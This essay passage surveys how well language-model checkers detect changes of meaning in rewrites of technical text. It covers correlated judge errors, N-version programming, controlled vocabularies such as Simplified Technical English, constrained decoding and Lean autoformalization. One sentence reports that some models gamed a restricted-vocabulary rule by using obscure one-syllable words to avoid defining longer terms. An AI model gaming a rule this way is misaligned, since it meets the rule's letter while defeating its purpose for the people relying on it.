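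Gorbett and colleagues addressed the comparison's one obvious flaw. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, error correlation was still lower across families. False agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with mass-mean probes and stayed at 8.4% with logistic ones, so the flaw doesn't account for the result.

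These figures come from probes, but most users see only a model's written answer. Of the datasets, RTE is the most relevant to rewrites because its task is to judge whether one text entails another. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own yes-or-no answers on RTE and corrected for a tendency to say yes, both models in a pair accepted 20.7% of the false claims.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

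Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without that knowledge. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and the rate at which this happens is a minimum for their false agreement:

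$$\Pr(\text{both models accept both claims}) \le \text{FA}.$$

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true claim, and the test catches those. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim ("larger") and reject the true one ("smaller"). These answers are consistent, so the test can't distinguish them from correct ones.

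After correcting for the tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset. No other analysis of the same verdicts could catch the rest without further assumptions, because the verdicts would be the same if the other claim in a pair were the true one.

A user could ask each checker whether a rewrite keeps the source's claim about how often something happens, and separately whether it changes that claim. A careless checker might contradict itself by saying yes to both. But if two checkers both treat "often" and "always" as equivalent, they will say yes to the first question and no to the second, and their shared error will go undetected. The test is therefore better at catching checkers that answer inconsistently than those that consistently make the same mistake. Consistent mistakes are more worrying when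 the same model family does both the rewriting and the checking.

### An auditor from another family

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) changed the family of one model in a fact-checking procedure. They used 300 claims, each supplied with a mix of relevant evidence and passages about other claims. The models could not search for more, so they had to decide from the supplied text, as a checker of rewrites does.

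In the Tribunal procedure, two roles propose quotations for or against a claim, and a program confirms that the quotations exist. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without seeing what the proposers said it showed. A program turns the findings into a verdict, called a certificate, or abstains if the auditor accepted none.

Pavlíček and colleagues found that 79% of the certificates were correct with Qwen 3.5 27B in every role, and 77% when Gemma 4 31B replaced it only as the auditor. Among the claims that Qwen 27B got wrong when it judged alone, the Tribunal's certificates were wrong in 24 of 52 cases with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with the Gemma auditor. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that using another model family made the audit more independent.

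This may be because, when each model judged alone, Qwen 27B shared more errors with Gemma than with its own smaller relative, Qwen 9B, after allowing for accuracy. On a scale like Goel and colleagues', where 0 means no more shared errors than accuracy predicts, Qwen 27B scored 0.78 with Gemma and 0.52 with Qwen 9B.

One claim named two men who had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, while Qwen 27B and Gemma answered that there was not enough information. The judges differed here in how strictly they compared the claim with the evidence, and the split did not follow family. Checkers of rewrites could split the same way over whether "the models tested" is close enough to "five open-weight models".

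Qwen 9B alone was right on 186 of the 300 claims. Asking it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised this to 196. Letting certificates from an all-9B Tribunal overrule its verdict gave 195. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens, about 19,000 per claim for the vote and 21,000 for the combination. The Tribunal's advantage is that it leaves quotations for a person to check, though a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant. In one test without the real evidence, a Tribunal refuted the claim that being vegan saves 365 animals a year by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365.

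The larger judges did worse than Qwen 9B on this test, mainly because they abstained more often. This may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers developed the prompt with the 9B model and ran every model with reasoning switched off.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli's widely discussed *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges carries only about two votes' worth of information. The nine models, from seven families, decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people.

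The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Putting that into the formula for the worth of several correlated answers gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

Adding more similar judges can't raise the effective number of independent votes above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Family made little difference, as the average correlation between judges was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The three most correlated pairs were all of judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family gave the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes.

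The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. A user needs some examples with known answers to find out which judge is best, but can use the same examples to check whether a panel is worth paying for.

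Some of the shared errors may arise because all nine models read sentences more strictly than ordinary people do, which Kohli's method would count as nine models making the same mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, since the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Several of the nine models, including GPT-4o, are now old, but newer panels may not be more independent, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

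### Why separately built checkers fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. The method assumes that separately written programs fail on different inputs. It was expensive, but according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are trying it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

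*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions, and each ran on a million test inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The experiment showed that nobody can calculate the benefit of extra versions by multiplying failure rates, though extra versions may still be useful.

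These programmers had no common training data or base model to explain the overlap. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, provide a model in which it arises anyway, because some inputs are harder than others. To apply it to checkers, let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen checker misses the change of meaning in passage $x$. Suppose that two checkers, each chosen at random, fail independently on any given passage. The chance that both miss the change is then $\theta(x)^2$, and averaging over all passages gives

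$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mu^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ is the average miss rate. The term $\mu^2$ is the answer under independence. The variance is zero only if every passage is equally hard, so in practice joint misses are always more common than independence predicts.

Here is an example with made-up rates:

| Passages | Share of all passages | One checker misses | Both miss |
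|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 6.9% | 3.6% |

Each checker misses 6.9% of the changes on average. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 0.5% of the changes, but they both miss 3.6%. The second checker catches 48% of the changes that the first one misses, compared with the 93% expected under independence. The correlation between their errors is 0.49, which is higher than Gorbett and colleagues found within families, although only the difficulty of the passages connects these two checkers.

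Rewrites seem to contain hard passages of this kind. Kaliutau's four judges came from different developers, and all of them approved many more planted edits once the surrounding sentences had changed. The seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested reacted least, on average, to a missing hedge.

This explanation is compatible with Kohli's finding that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences, and a passage can be hard for models but easy for people. For example, a missing "roughly" is obvious to anyone who compares the two sentences, so people wouldn't disagree about it.

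The model also shows what kind of second checker would help most. If the two checkers come from different pools, with average miss rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and difficulties $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the chance that both miss a change is

$$\mu_1\mu_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2).$$

The covariance is negative if one checker tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose the second checker also misses 60% of the changes in a tenth of the passages and 1% elsewhere, but the first misses only 1% in that tenth. Each checker is as accurate as before, but they now jointly miss only 0.13% of changes, which is less than if their misses were independent.

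The second checker should find different passages hard than the first does, but choosing one with a different developer or design doesn't guarantee that. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the judges' verdicts repeated its answer, whereas 50.3% would be expected to if their errors were independent. Using Jev first and passing its uncertain cases to a model judge saved money, but because the judges shared so many of Jev's errors, it added at most 2.7 points of accuracy over the best single judge, even with ideal settings.

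A program that compares numbers is more likely than a model from another family to make its mistakes on different passages from the rewriter, because the fluency of the rewrite doesn't affect it. Changing the task can also help. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a verifier can improve on its own model's work if it has a narrower question or looks up evidence that the first attempt left out. A checker from the rewriter's family with a list of the source's commitments may well do better than an unrelated model told only to compare the two texts.

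### Majority votes and single objections

Whether a panel helps also depends on how it combines the verdicts. In a majority vote, one checker that notices a change is outvoted by two that miss it. A panel can instead reject a rewrite if any checker objects. The table shows the results of both rules for the easy and hard passages above. The last column assumes that each checker wrongly objects to 5% of faithful rewrites, independently of the others.

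| Number of checkers | Changes missed, majority vote | Changes missed, any objection counts | Faithful rewrites rejected, any objection counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 2.2% | 14% |
| 9 | 7.3% | 0.1% | 37% |

Voting barely helps here, and nine checkers do worse than one. On a hard passage each checker misses the change 60% of the time, so the majority is usually wrong, and a larger panel is wrong more often. Pavlíček and colleagues' vote of five did help, but only modestly, and mainly by reducing the effect of passage order.

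Rejecting a rewrite if any checker objects catches far more changes in meaning but also causes more false rejections. This is usually worthwhile for a technical result. The 0.1% figure is too low, though, because there may be changes that every checker always misses.

### Accuracy against difference

When there is only one checker, the best choice is the one that approves the fewest of the rewriter's changes of meaning without rejecting too many faithful rewrites. Its family is only a clue to how well it will do this, so there is no need to balance accuracy against difference. A strong checker from the rewriter's family can do better than a weak one from another family, as Tanveer's Llama reviewer shows.

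When adding a second checker, both its accuracy and its correlation with the first matter. In the earlier example, two related models miss 10% and 5% of errors, and 2.9% of errors are missed by both. Replacing the second with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26 instead of 0.36, would cut the joint misses to 2.2%. But the advantage disappears once the new model's own miss rate reaches about 7.7%. I would therefore choose the model from another family unless the related one is clearly more accurate.

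A small test is more informative than either rule. An author or a lab could collect 50 rewrites in which a person has found a change of meaning, run the candidate checkers on all of them, and count the changes that both checkers in each pair miss. The test should also include some faithful rewrites, to count false rejections.

Fifty examples are enough to reject a bad pair of checkers, but not to prove that a pair is safe. Even if the two checkers never miss the same change in those fifty, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as 6% (the upper 95% limit). In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that, for software that must almost never fail, testing can't establish that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates, and that nobody should simply assume it.

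### What disagreement shows

If two checkers disagree about whether a commitment survived, one of them is wrong, provided that the question has a clear answer. Disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to check the rewrite. In Kohli's main test, the majority verdict was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed, but only 63.1% of the time when any dissented.

Agreement is a much weaker signal. Nine independent judges of that accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts, but Kohli's panel was wrong on 9.1%. Gorbett and colleagues found that a second probe agreed with the more accurate probe on about three fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

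Large panels also disagree far too often for anyone to review every disagreement in a long paper. At least one of Kohli's judges dissented on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Two checkers would disagree less often, and asking them about named commitments would at least show the author which phrase to compare.

Sometimes the checkers disagree though neither has made a mistake. The source may be ambiguous, or one checker may be stricter, like the judges that required the names of the men who threw the bacon. A difference in strictness will recur in every similar passage, so it is better to settle it once in the instructions, for example by stating whether "the models tested" may replace "five open-weight models".

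## Does a restricted vocabulary keep the meaning fixed?

A restricted vocabulary doesn't keep the meaning fixed, though it can make some changes easier to find. A program can confirm that every word of a rewrite is on an approved list, but that doesn't show that the rewrite makes the same claims as the source. A short list can even cause changes in meaning, because the rewriter has to paraphrase every technical term that isn't on it.

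A restricted vocabulary is appealing because many disagreements between checkers are about wording. If a rewriter can't replace "five open-weight models" with "the models tested", checkers don't have to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing.

### Common words, approved words and defined words

The simplest restriction is a list of common words. Ogden's Basic English, published in 1930 to help people around the world communicate, has 850 root words. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) lists the 18 verbs in Basic English. Writers combine these with other words to replace missing verbs, as in "put in" for "insert". "Up Goer Five", from the web comic xkcd, uses only the 1,000 most common English words. Its title is the rocket name "Saturn Five" rewritten in those words.

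A controlled language restricts grammar and meaning as well as words. The best-known example is ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English (STE), used by writers of aircraft maintenance manuals. The European aerospace and defence association ASD owns the standard and issued the current version in January 2025. It has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each of which generally has one meaning and one part of speech. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of STEMG, which maintains the standard, "fall" means only to move down by the force of gravity, so writers can't use it for a price or a refusal rate. They use "start" instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate". They may also use technical nouns and verbs from their own field, which the dictionary doesn't list.

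A writer can also add words to a restricted vocabulary by defining them. In his 1998 talk "Growing a Language", Guy Steele began with words of one syllable and defined each longer word before using it. *Grow-Speech Specification*, a page on Gwern.net, turns this method into rules for language models. A definition may contain only words that are already allowed, and the new word can be used once the defining sentence ends. For example, the page defines "define" as "to set down what a word will mean from then on". A writer could define "benchmark" in the same way and then use it freely.

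### More precision usually means less to say

Kuhn's survey rates 100 controlled versions of English from 1 to 5 on several scales, including precision and expressiveness. Precision is the degree to which a reader can get the meaning from the text alone. Expressiveness is the range of things the language can state. Ordinary English has the lowest precision and the highest expressiveness.

| Language | Main restriction | Precision | Expressiveness |
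|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | None | 1 | 5 |
| E-Prime | No form of the verb "to be" | 1 | 5 |
| Basic English | 850 root words, simpler grammar | 2 | 5 |
| Simplified Technical English | Approved words with approved meanings | 2 | 5 |
| Ford's Standard Language | Commands for assembly plants, in a set pattern | 3 | 1 |
| Attempto Controlled English | Sentences that a program can translate into logic | 4 | 3 |
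| Sowa's syllogisms | Four patterns, such as "Every A is a B" | 5 | 1 |

Precision and expressiveness have a rank correlation of −0.66 across the survey. Every language that can express anything scores at most 2 for precision, a level at which automatic interpretation is still unreliable. E-Prime shows that a restriction need not add any precision. Lean, a formal language that many mathematicians use, is an extreme restriction that fixes the meaning of every statement.

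The scales are too coarse to show a difference that matters for technical results. Basic English and STE get the same scores, although Basic English makes writers paraphrase "fine-tuning" and STE lets them keep it. Both can express the idea, but Kuhn's expressiveness scale doesn't measure how many words they need. The precision scale also doesn't measure whether a rewrite is faithful to the original. "Every model is a refuser" is perfectly precise as a sentence in a syllogism, but it misreports the invented result.

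The meaning of hedges is hard to fix even in relatively precise controlled languages. Attempto Controlled English allows words like "may", but many conclusions drawn from sentences with these words depend on background rules that someone has to add. Two programs with different rules could therefore draw different conclusions from the same sentence.

### What a program gains from a list

The clearest benefit of a restricted vocabulary is that a program can check whether a text follows it. The program reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "models" counts as "model", and looks it up in the list of allowed words. For Grow-Speech, it reads from left to right, counts syllables with a pronouncing dictionary and keeps a list of the words defined so far.

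Checking that a word has its approved meaning is harder. "Refusals fell" would pass a simple look-up because "fall" is in the STE dictionary, even though STE doesn't allow this sense of the word. Caterpillar, the machinery company, had a similar problem with a controlled language that it introduced in 1971. Its 800 to 1,000 words had one meaning each, but many of those meanings were broad, so readers had to work out from context what a word referred to. Kuhn reports that Caterpillar dropped the language in 1982, partly because the company couldn't enforce the guidelines in its documents.

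A controlled language can also make two texts easier to compare. If each idea has only one approved word, there is less reason to change that word in a faithful rewrite, so a changed word is more likely to signal a changed claim. STEMG similarly argues that controlled words and sentences make a text easier to translate, including by language models, because they reduce variation in the source. The benefit for checking is greatest if the source is already in the controlled language, but few research papers are.

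### Holding a model to the list

One can simply ask a model to use certain words and avoid others. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two open-weight models with 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using a few forbidden ones. Google's small Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words on 34.0% of cards when the prompt didn't list them and 91.2% when it did. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied on 97.4% of cards when it reasoned first, but on only 72.2% when it didn't. Prompting would probably work less well for Basic English, which bans nearly all words, whereas Taboo bans only a few.

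Another method is to generate a whole text, reject it if it contains a word outside the allowed list, and try again. This is simple, but longer texts take many more attempts. If each word has a 95% chance of being on the list, independently of the others, a 28-word sentence passes 24% of the time. A 100-word paragraph passes 0.6% of the time, or about once in 170 attempts.

Masking prevents forbidden words from appearing. A language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and masking sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. Because tokens are often only parts of words, this can block permitted words too. One Taboo card banned the Italian phrase "per la miseria", and masking every token that shared a beginning with its parts removed 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions. Candussio and colleagues therefore also tried letting the model finish each word, then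 going back to choose a different token if the word was forbidden. With these two methods, Gemma complied on 98.5% and 96.4% of cards. Nearly all the remaining failures came from giving away the target word, which neither method blocked.

A subtler problem with masking is that it checks only the next token. Suppose a model begins a sentence with opening A 60% of the time and opening B 40% of the time. The probability that the rest of the sentence uses only allowed words is 1% after A and 50% after B. Texts that begin with A and comply then have a total probability of $0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.6\%$, and those that begin with B and comply have $0.4 \times 0.5 = 20\%$. Among compliant texts, A should therefore appear about 3% of the time. With masking, the model still begins with A 60% of the time, because A itself contains no forbidden words, and then has to finish the sentence with words it would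 rarely use there.

What one would like is to sample from the texts that the model would naturally write, keeping only those that comply. McCurdy, Hoover Vigly and colleagues (2026), in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, write this target as

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\varphi(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,\varphi(y)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for a text $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ is 1 if the text meets the requirements and 0 if it doesn't. Rejecting and retrying samples from this distribution exactly, but slowly. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates it by writing several drafts in parallel. The program extends every draft by a token, scores it, and from time to time drops the unpromising drafts and copies the better ones. A draft that began with A would soon run into forbidden words and lose its place to one that began with B.

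McCurdy and colleagues wanted small models to practise particular grammar with learners of English, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". In one test they also limited the vocabulary to about 3,400 word forms that an advanced beginner would know. With four drafts, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, produced the required grammar 95% of the time without the word limit and 85% with it. Doubling the number of drafts raised the restricted figure to 94%. More drafts slow the models down, but most still wrote more than 100 words a minute with 32 drafts.

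These results show that even a tiny model can follow a strict list. They don't measure whether the text kept a source's meaning, because there was no source. The requirements in $\varphi$ could include fidelity to a source, but the program would then need a checker to score it, and any change in meaning that the checker missed would remain in the text.

### Compliance without fidelity

In the Taboo study, people also tried to guess the target words from the models' descriptions, so it shows how well compliant text communicates. They guessed 38% of the words when masking or backtracking enforced the rules and 23% when only a prompt did, but each figure comes from about 60 guesses, so the difference may be chance. The gap between the models and human writers is clearer. When people wrote careful descriptions of other cards, 97.5% of the descriptions obeyed the rules and readers guessed 85%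 of the words. Full compliance clearly didn't make the models' descriptions informative, though both models were small and Taboo deliberately bans the most helpful words.

People find tight limits difficult too. In *Greedy or not, here I come*, Clark, Chen and Nicolae (2026) asked people a wide range of questions and limited the words they could use in their answers, in the strictest case to 250 very common ones. They compared these answers with ones sampled from a language model in two ways. Greedy sampling chooses each word without planning for the rest of the sentence, as masking does. Globally optimal sampling aims for the best complete answer, and they approximated it with sequential Monte Carlo.

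People generally wrote more like the greedy sampler, though the more skilled ones were more likely to revise. When the limits were strict, both people and the two samplers relied on words that carry little meaning by themselves. This suggests that vague wording comes from the short word list as well as from poor planning. Better sampling may therefore produce smoother sentences without making them as specific as the source.

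*Grow-Speech Specification* reports that some models exploited the vocabulary restriction by using obscure one-syllable words, such as "apt", to avoid defining longer ones. It proposes a version that starts from the 1,000 "Up Goer Five" words, because syllable count is a poor guide to difficulty.

The page also includes a small example of a technical text put into restricted words: its own rules, which GPT-5.5 Pro rewrote in Grow-Speech. The rewrite keeps most of the rules. But it changes a word's "technical sense" to its "craft sense", and "hyphenated" words to "dash words", although a hyphen and a dash are different marks. GPT-5.5 Pro could have defined "hyphen" and "technical" and then used them. A reader who knows the original can guess what the replacements mean, but someone who has only the rewrite might look for the wrong punctuation mark.

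### The invented result in common words

The invented result about refusals has 28 words. Here is a version in common words, in the style of "Up Goer Five":

"We took five talking computers that anyone can have and taught them more, using D. After that, three of them said no about eight more times in every hundred when we asked the questions in B. We are pretty sure the real number is between two and fourteen. We did not try computers that only their makers can have."

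This has 64 words and keeps all the numbers except the 95%, as well as the word "about". But most of the technical terms have lost some of their meaning.

| Source | Common words | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | "taught them more" | Could also mean putting D in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters alone |
| Refusals | "said no" | Could include a correct "no" to a yes-or-no question |
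| Benchmark | "the questions in B" | Omits the scoring rule that decides which answers count as refusals |
| Open-weight | "anyone can have" | Doesn't say that people can download the parameters |
| 95% interval | "pretty sure" | Omits how sure, and how the authors worked it out |

The sentence about the three models is also easy to misread, because "said no more often" briefly looks like "no more often than before". The longer word "refused" would have avoided the problem.

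The interval is the hardest part to put into common words. If it is a confidence interval, an accurate version would be something like "If we did all this again and again, and worked out a low and a high number each time in the same way, the real number would be between them about 95 times in every hundred. This time the low number was 2 and the high number was 14." That replaces five words with 49 and brings the whole rewrite to 101.

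That explanation may also be wrong. Some statisticians report a Bayesian interval instead, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the assumptions. The source has only "95% interval", which could mean either type. A rewriter who has to explain the term instead of keeping it must choose one, and so may add a claim that the author didn't make.

Fine-tuning a model on D is a way of teaching it more, so some of the vaguer phrases would be acceptable in a summary, but not in a polished version.

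STE would do better with this sentence, because "fine-tuning", "benchmark" and "95% interval" could count as technical nouns. An STE writer would still have to change "about 8 points" to "approximately 8 points", since STE approves "about" only in the sense of "concerned with", but this change is harmless and removes an ambiguity. STE also allows the passive only when nobody knows who did the action, so "closed models were not tested" might become "we did not test closed models". This changes the meaning slightly, because the original could mean that nobody had tested them, while the new version leaves open that someone else had.

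### Common words and missing hedges

Common words usually have more senses than technical ones. Kuhn quotes a sample sentence of Basic English in which women "got their hats off" and a cameraman did not "get off the ship". The two uses are easy to tell apart because everyone knows about hats and ships, but readers of a research paper may not know enough about its subject to choose the right sense. Kuhn nevertheless rates Basic English as more precise than full English overall, since its rules also remove many ambiguous words and constructions. A particular technical term may well still be clearer than its replacement.

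Hedges can disappear even when the list includes words for them. Basic English has "may" and "seem" but not the verb "suggest". "The results suggest" could become "it seems from the results", but a careless rewriter might choose the shorter "the results say". A compliance check would accept both because they use only permitted words.

Style rules can have the same effect. The rules of Caterpillar's language included "Make positive statements" and "Avoid conditional tenses". These rules suit a service manual, where "lift heavy objects with a lifting beam only" is better than describing what might happen otherwise. A model that applied them literally to a research paper could remove "would" from a prediction, or turn "no one tested closed models" into a positive statement about the models someone did test.

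A request for "simple language" without a word list also makes models leave out qualifications. Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025), in *Simplifications are Absolutists*, asked five models to define English nouns with several distinct meanings, such as "bat". They counted a definition as complete if it gave all the word's meanings or indicated that there might be others, for example by asking which context the user meant. The table gives the range across the five models.

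| Request | Complete definitions | Definitions indicating that there might be other meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the definition of …?" | 69–84% | 23–78% |
| The same, "in simple language" | 22–44% | 5–26% |
| "Explain … like I am 5 years old" | 1–16% | 0–10% |

The last column is more relevant to hedges. The models added "this word can mean other things too" much less often in simple language, although simple language doesn't prevent them from saying it. The paper's text gives 37% as the highest score for complete definitions in simple language, but its table lists 44% for another model, Qwen3-30B.

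Adding the reminder "Keep in mind that some words have more than one meaning" raised completeness by 29 to 51 percentage points for the five-year-old's version. But it lowered GPT-4o mini's score on the ordinary request by 17 points, so reminders need testing too. Ellinger and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer complete answers. On words not used in that training, its score for simple language rose from 50% to 76%, which suggests that the model could already give the other meanings but tended to leave them out.

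These results don't apply directly to rewriting, because the models had no context to show which meaning the user wanted. A paper usually makes the meaning clear, so a rewriter is right to leave out the animal when "bat" means the sports equipment. The risk of leaving out a needed meaning is greatest when a model writes a glossary or defines a term for a growing vocabulary. If it defines "model" as a computer program that learns from data, that definition applies to every later use of the word, even where it refers to a statistical equation or a laboratory mouse.

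### Whether readers understand controlled English better

Studies of Simplified English with human readers have had mixed results. The largest positive one, *Simplified English for aircraft workcards* (1996), gave 175 working aircraft technicians maintenance instructions in either Simplified English or the usual form. Those who read Simplified English did significantly better on a comprehension test. The benefit was largest for difficult instructions and for technicians who weren't native English speakers.

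Two later studies of non-native speakers found no significant effect. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) tested 148 Mexican mechanics, students and instructors. *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (Stewart, 1998) tested 41 students from 21 countries. In both studies the average result favoured Simplified English, and Stewart's data suggested that weaker readers gained more. With only 41 people, Stewart could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Together, the three studies suggest that Simplified English probably helps somewhat, mostly for readers who have difficulty with the original.

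Performance on a task is a more direct measure than a comprehension test. Drury, an engineer at the University at Buffalo, reports an experiment in which people worked on a small engine using the original instructions, a Simplified English version, or a hybrid of the two. They made fewer errors with Simplified English than with the original, but more with the hybrid, and Drury recommends avoiding hybrids. Instructions that follow the rules only partly may therefore be worse than instructions that ignore them.

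All four studies measured how well people understood or followed a text. A rewrite could score well on such a test and still change the meaning. For example, if a clearly written instruction gave too high a torque for a bolt, readers would understand it and overtighten the bolt. STEMG maintains that STE doesn't change the meaning of technical texts "if correctly used", because the standard requires writers with a high level of technical and linguistic expertise. By that reasoning, fidelity depends on the writer's expertise, which a language model following the same dictionary may not have.

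### Locking terms, numbers and hedges

A reasonable compromise is to lock the parts of a text that matter most to its meaning and let the rewriter change the rest. STE already does something like this with technical nouns and verbs, which writers take from glossaries, engineering drawings and other official documents. For a research paper, the author or a program would also lock numbers and their units, and hedges such as "about" and "may". A program could then check that every locked phrase appears in the rewrite. It could also enforce the locks during writing by using sequential Monte Carlo, which can combine several requirements, as McCurdy and colleagues did with grammar and vocabulary.

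Locking whole phrases works better than locking single words. A program that locked each word separately would accept the earlier rewrite that swapped "closed" and "open-weight", but one that locked the phrase "three of five open-weight models" would reject it.

Hedges also need to be locked together with the words they modify. If only "may" is locked in "Fine-tuning on D may also raise refusals in closed models," a rewriter could produce "Fine-tuning on D also raises refusals in closed models, which may interest developers." The word "may" now applies to the developers' interest, and the claim about refusals is no longer hedged. Locking "may also raise" would prevent this, but the rewriter could then no longer change the verb.

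The invented result is so dense that locking its terms, numbers, hedge and final negation leaves only five of its 28 words free to change: "in", "raised", "on", "by" and "were". The rewriter can still reverse the finding by replacing "raised" with "lowered", which leaves every locked phrase intact. The program would also accept an added clause such as "which makes the models safer to deploy", because it checks only that the locked phrases are present.

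Locking terms is therefore most useful in the sentences around a result, which explain the reason for the experiment or what a term means. A rewriter can shorten and simplify those sentences considerably while leaving "95% interval" as it is. A definition beside the term can help readers who don't know it. The definition can still be wrong, but the author can check it once instead of checking a new paraphrase each time the term appears. For the result itself, it may be better to copy the sentence from the source.

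## What happens when the rewrite is in a formal language?

A rewrite in a formal language such as Lean has a precise meaning. A program can check its proof with near certainty, and can sometimes prove that two formal versions of a result are equivalent. But the program can't check the formal statement against the English source, so a person or a model still has to judge whether the two mean the same thing. In recent tests, the share of well-formed statements that meant something else ranged from perhaps a few percent, for the newest models on textbook mathematics, to more than four fifths on postgraduate and research problems.

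### What Lean certifies

Autoformalization means translating mathematics from ordinary language into a language that a program can check. All the studies below use Lean and its shared library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib.

A Lean theorem consists of hypotheses, a conclusion and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules. A writer who has a statement but no proof can put `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean then compiles the statement after checking only that it is well formed, for example that it applies each function to the right kind of object.

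Here is the extreme value theorem, which holds that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum there:

```lean
theorem extreme_value (K : Set ℝ) (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hK : IsCompact K) (hne : K.Nonempty) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := by sorry
```

`K` is a set of real numbers and `f` is a function. The hypotheses are that `K` is compact (closed and bounded), that it contains at least one point, and that `f` is continuous on it. The last line is the conclusion, that `K` has a point `x` where `f` is at least as large as anywhere else in `K`.

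A rewriter could easily leave out `hne`, the hypothesis that the set is nonempty, because people rarely mention it. The shorter statement still compiles, but it is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point at which `f` could reach a maximum. Someone trying to prove the statement would probably discover the mistake.

An added hypothesis is harder to notice. If the statement also assumes that `f` is constant, the theorem becomes trivial, and Lean accepts its proof just as it would accept a proof of the real theorem. If the hypotheses contradict each other, Lean will even accept a proof that they imply $0 = 1$. Trying to prove a formal statement can therefore reveal that it is too strong, provided the extra claim is false, but not that it is too weak, because anything that follows from a true theorem is also true.

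Formal statements don't help much with empirical claims such as the invented result about refusals. Lean has no definition of a refusal, and a proof about an undefined term would show nothing about real models. In most papers, only the theorems can be written in Lean.

### Statements that compile but mean something else

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a statement compiles but has the wrong meaning. They had models translate 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. A statement can have several good translations, so there was no answer key. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judges from different model families, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

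The main system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could get a draft from a specialised model, search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% were also accepted by both judges. Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected by at least one judge, and a majority confirmed 54 of them as errors. At least 24% of the agent's translations therefore compiled but stated the wrong theorem.

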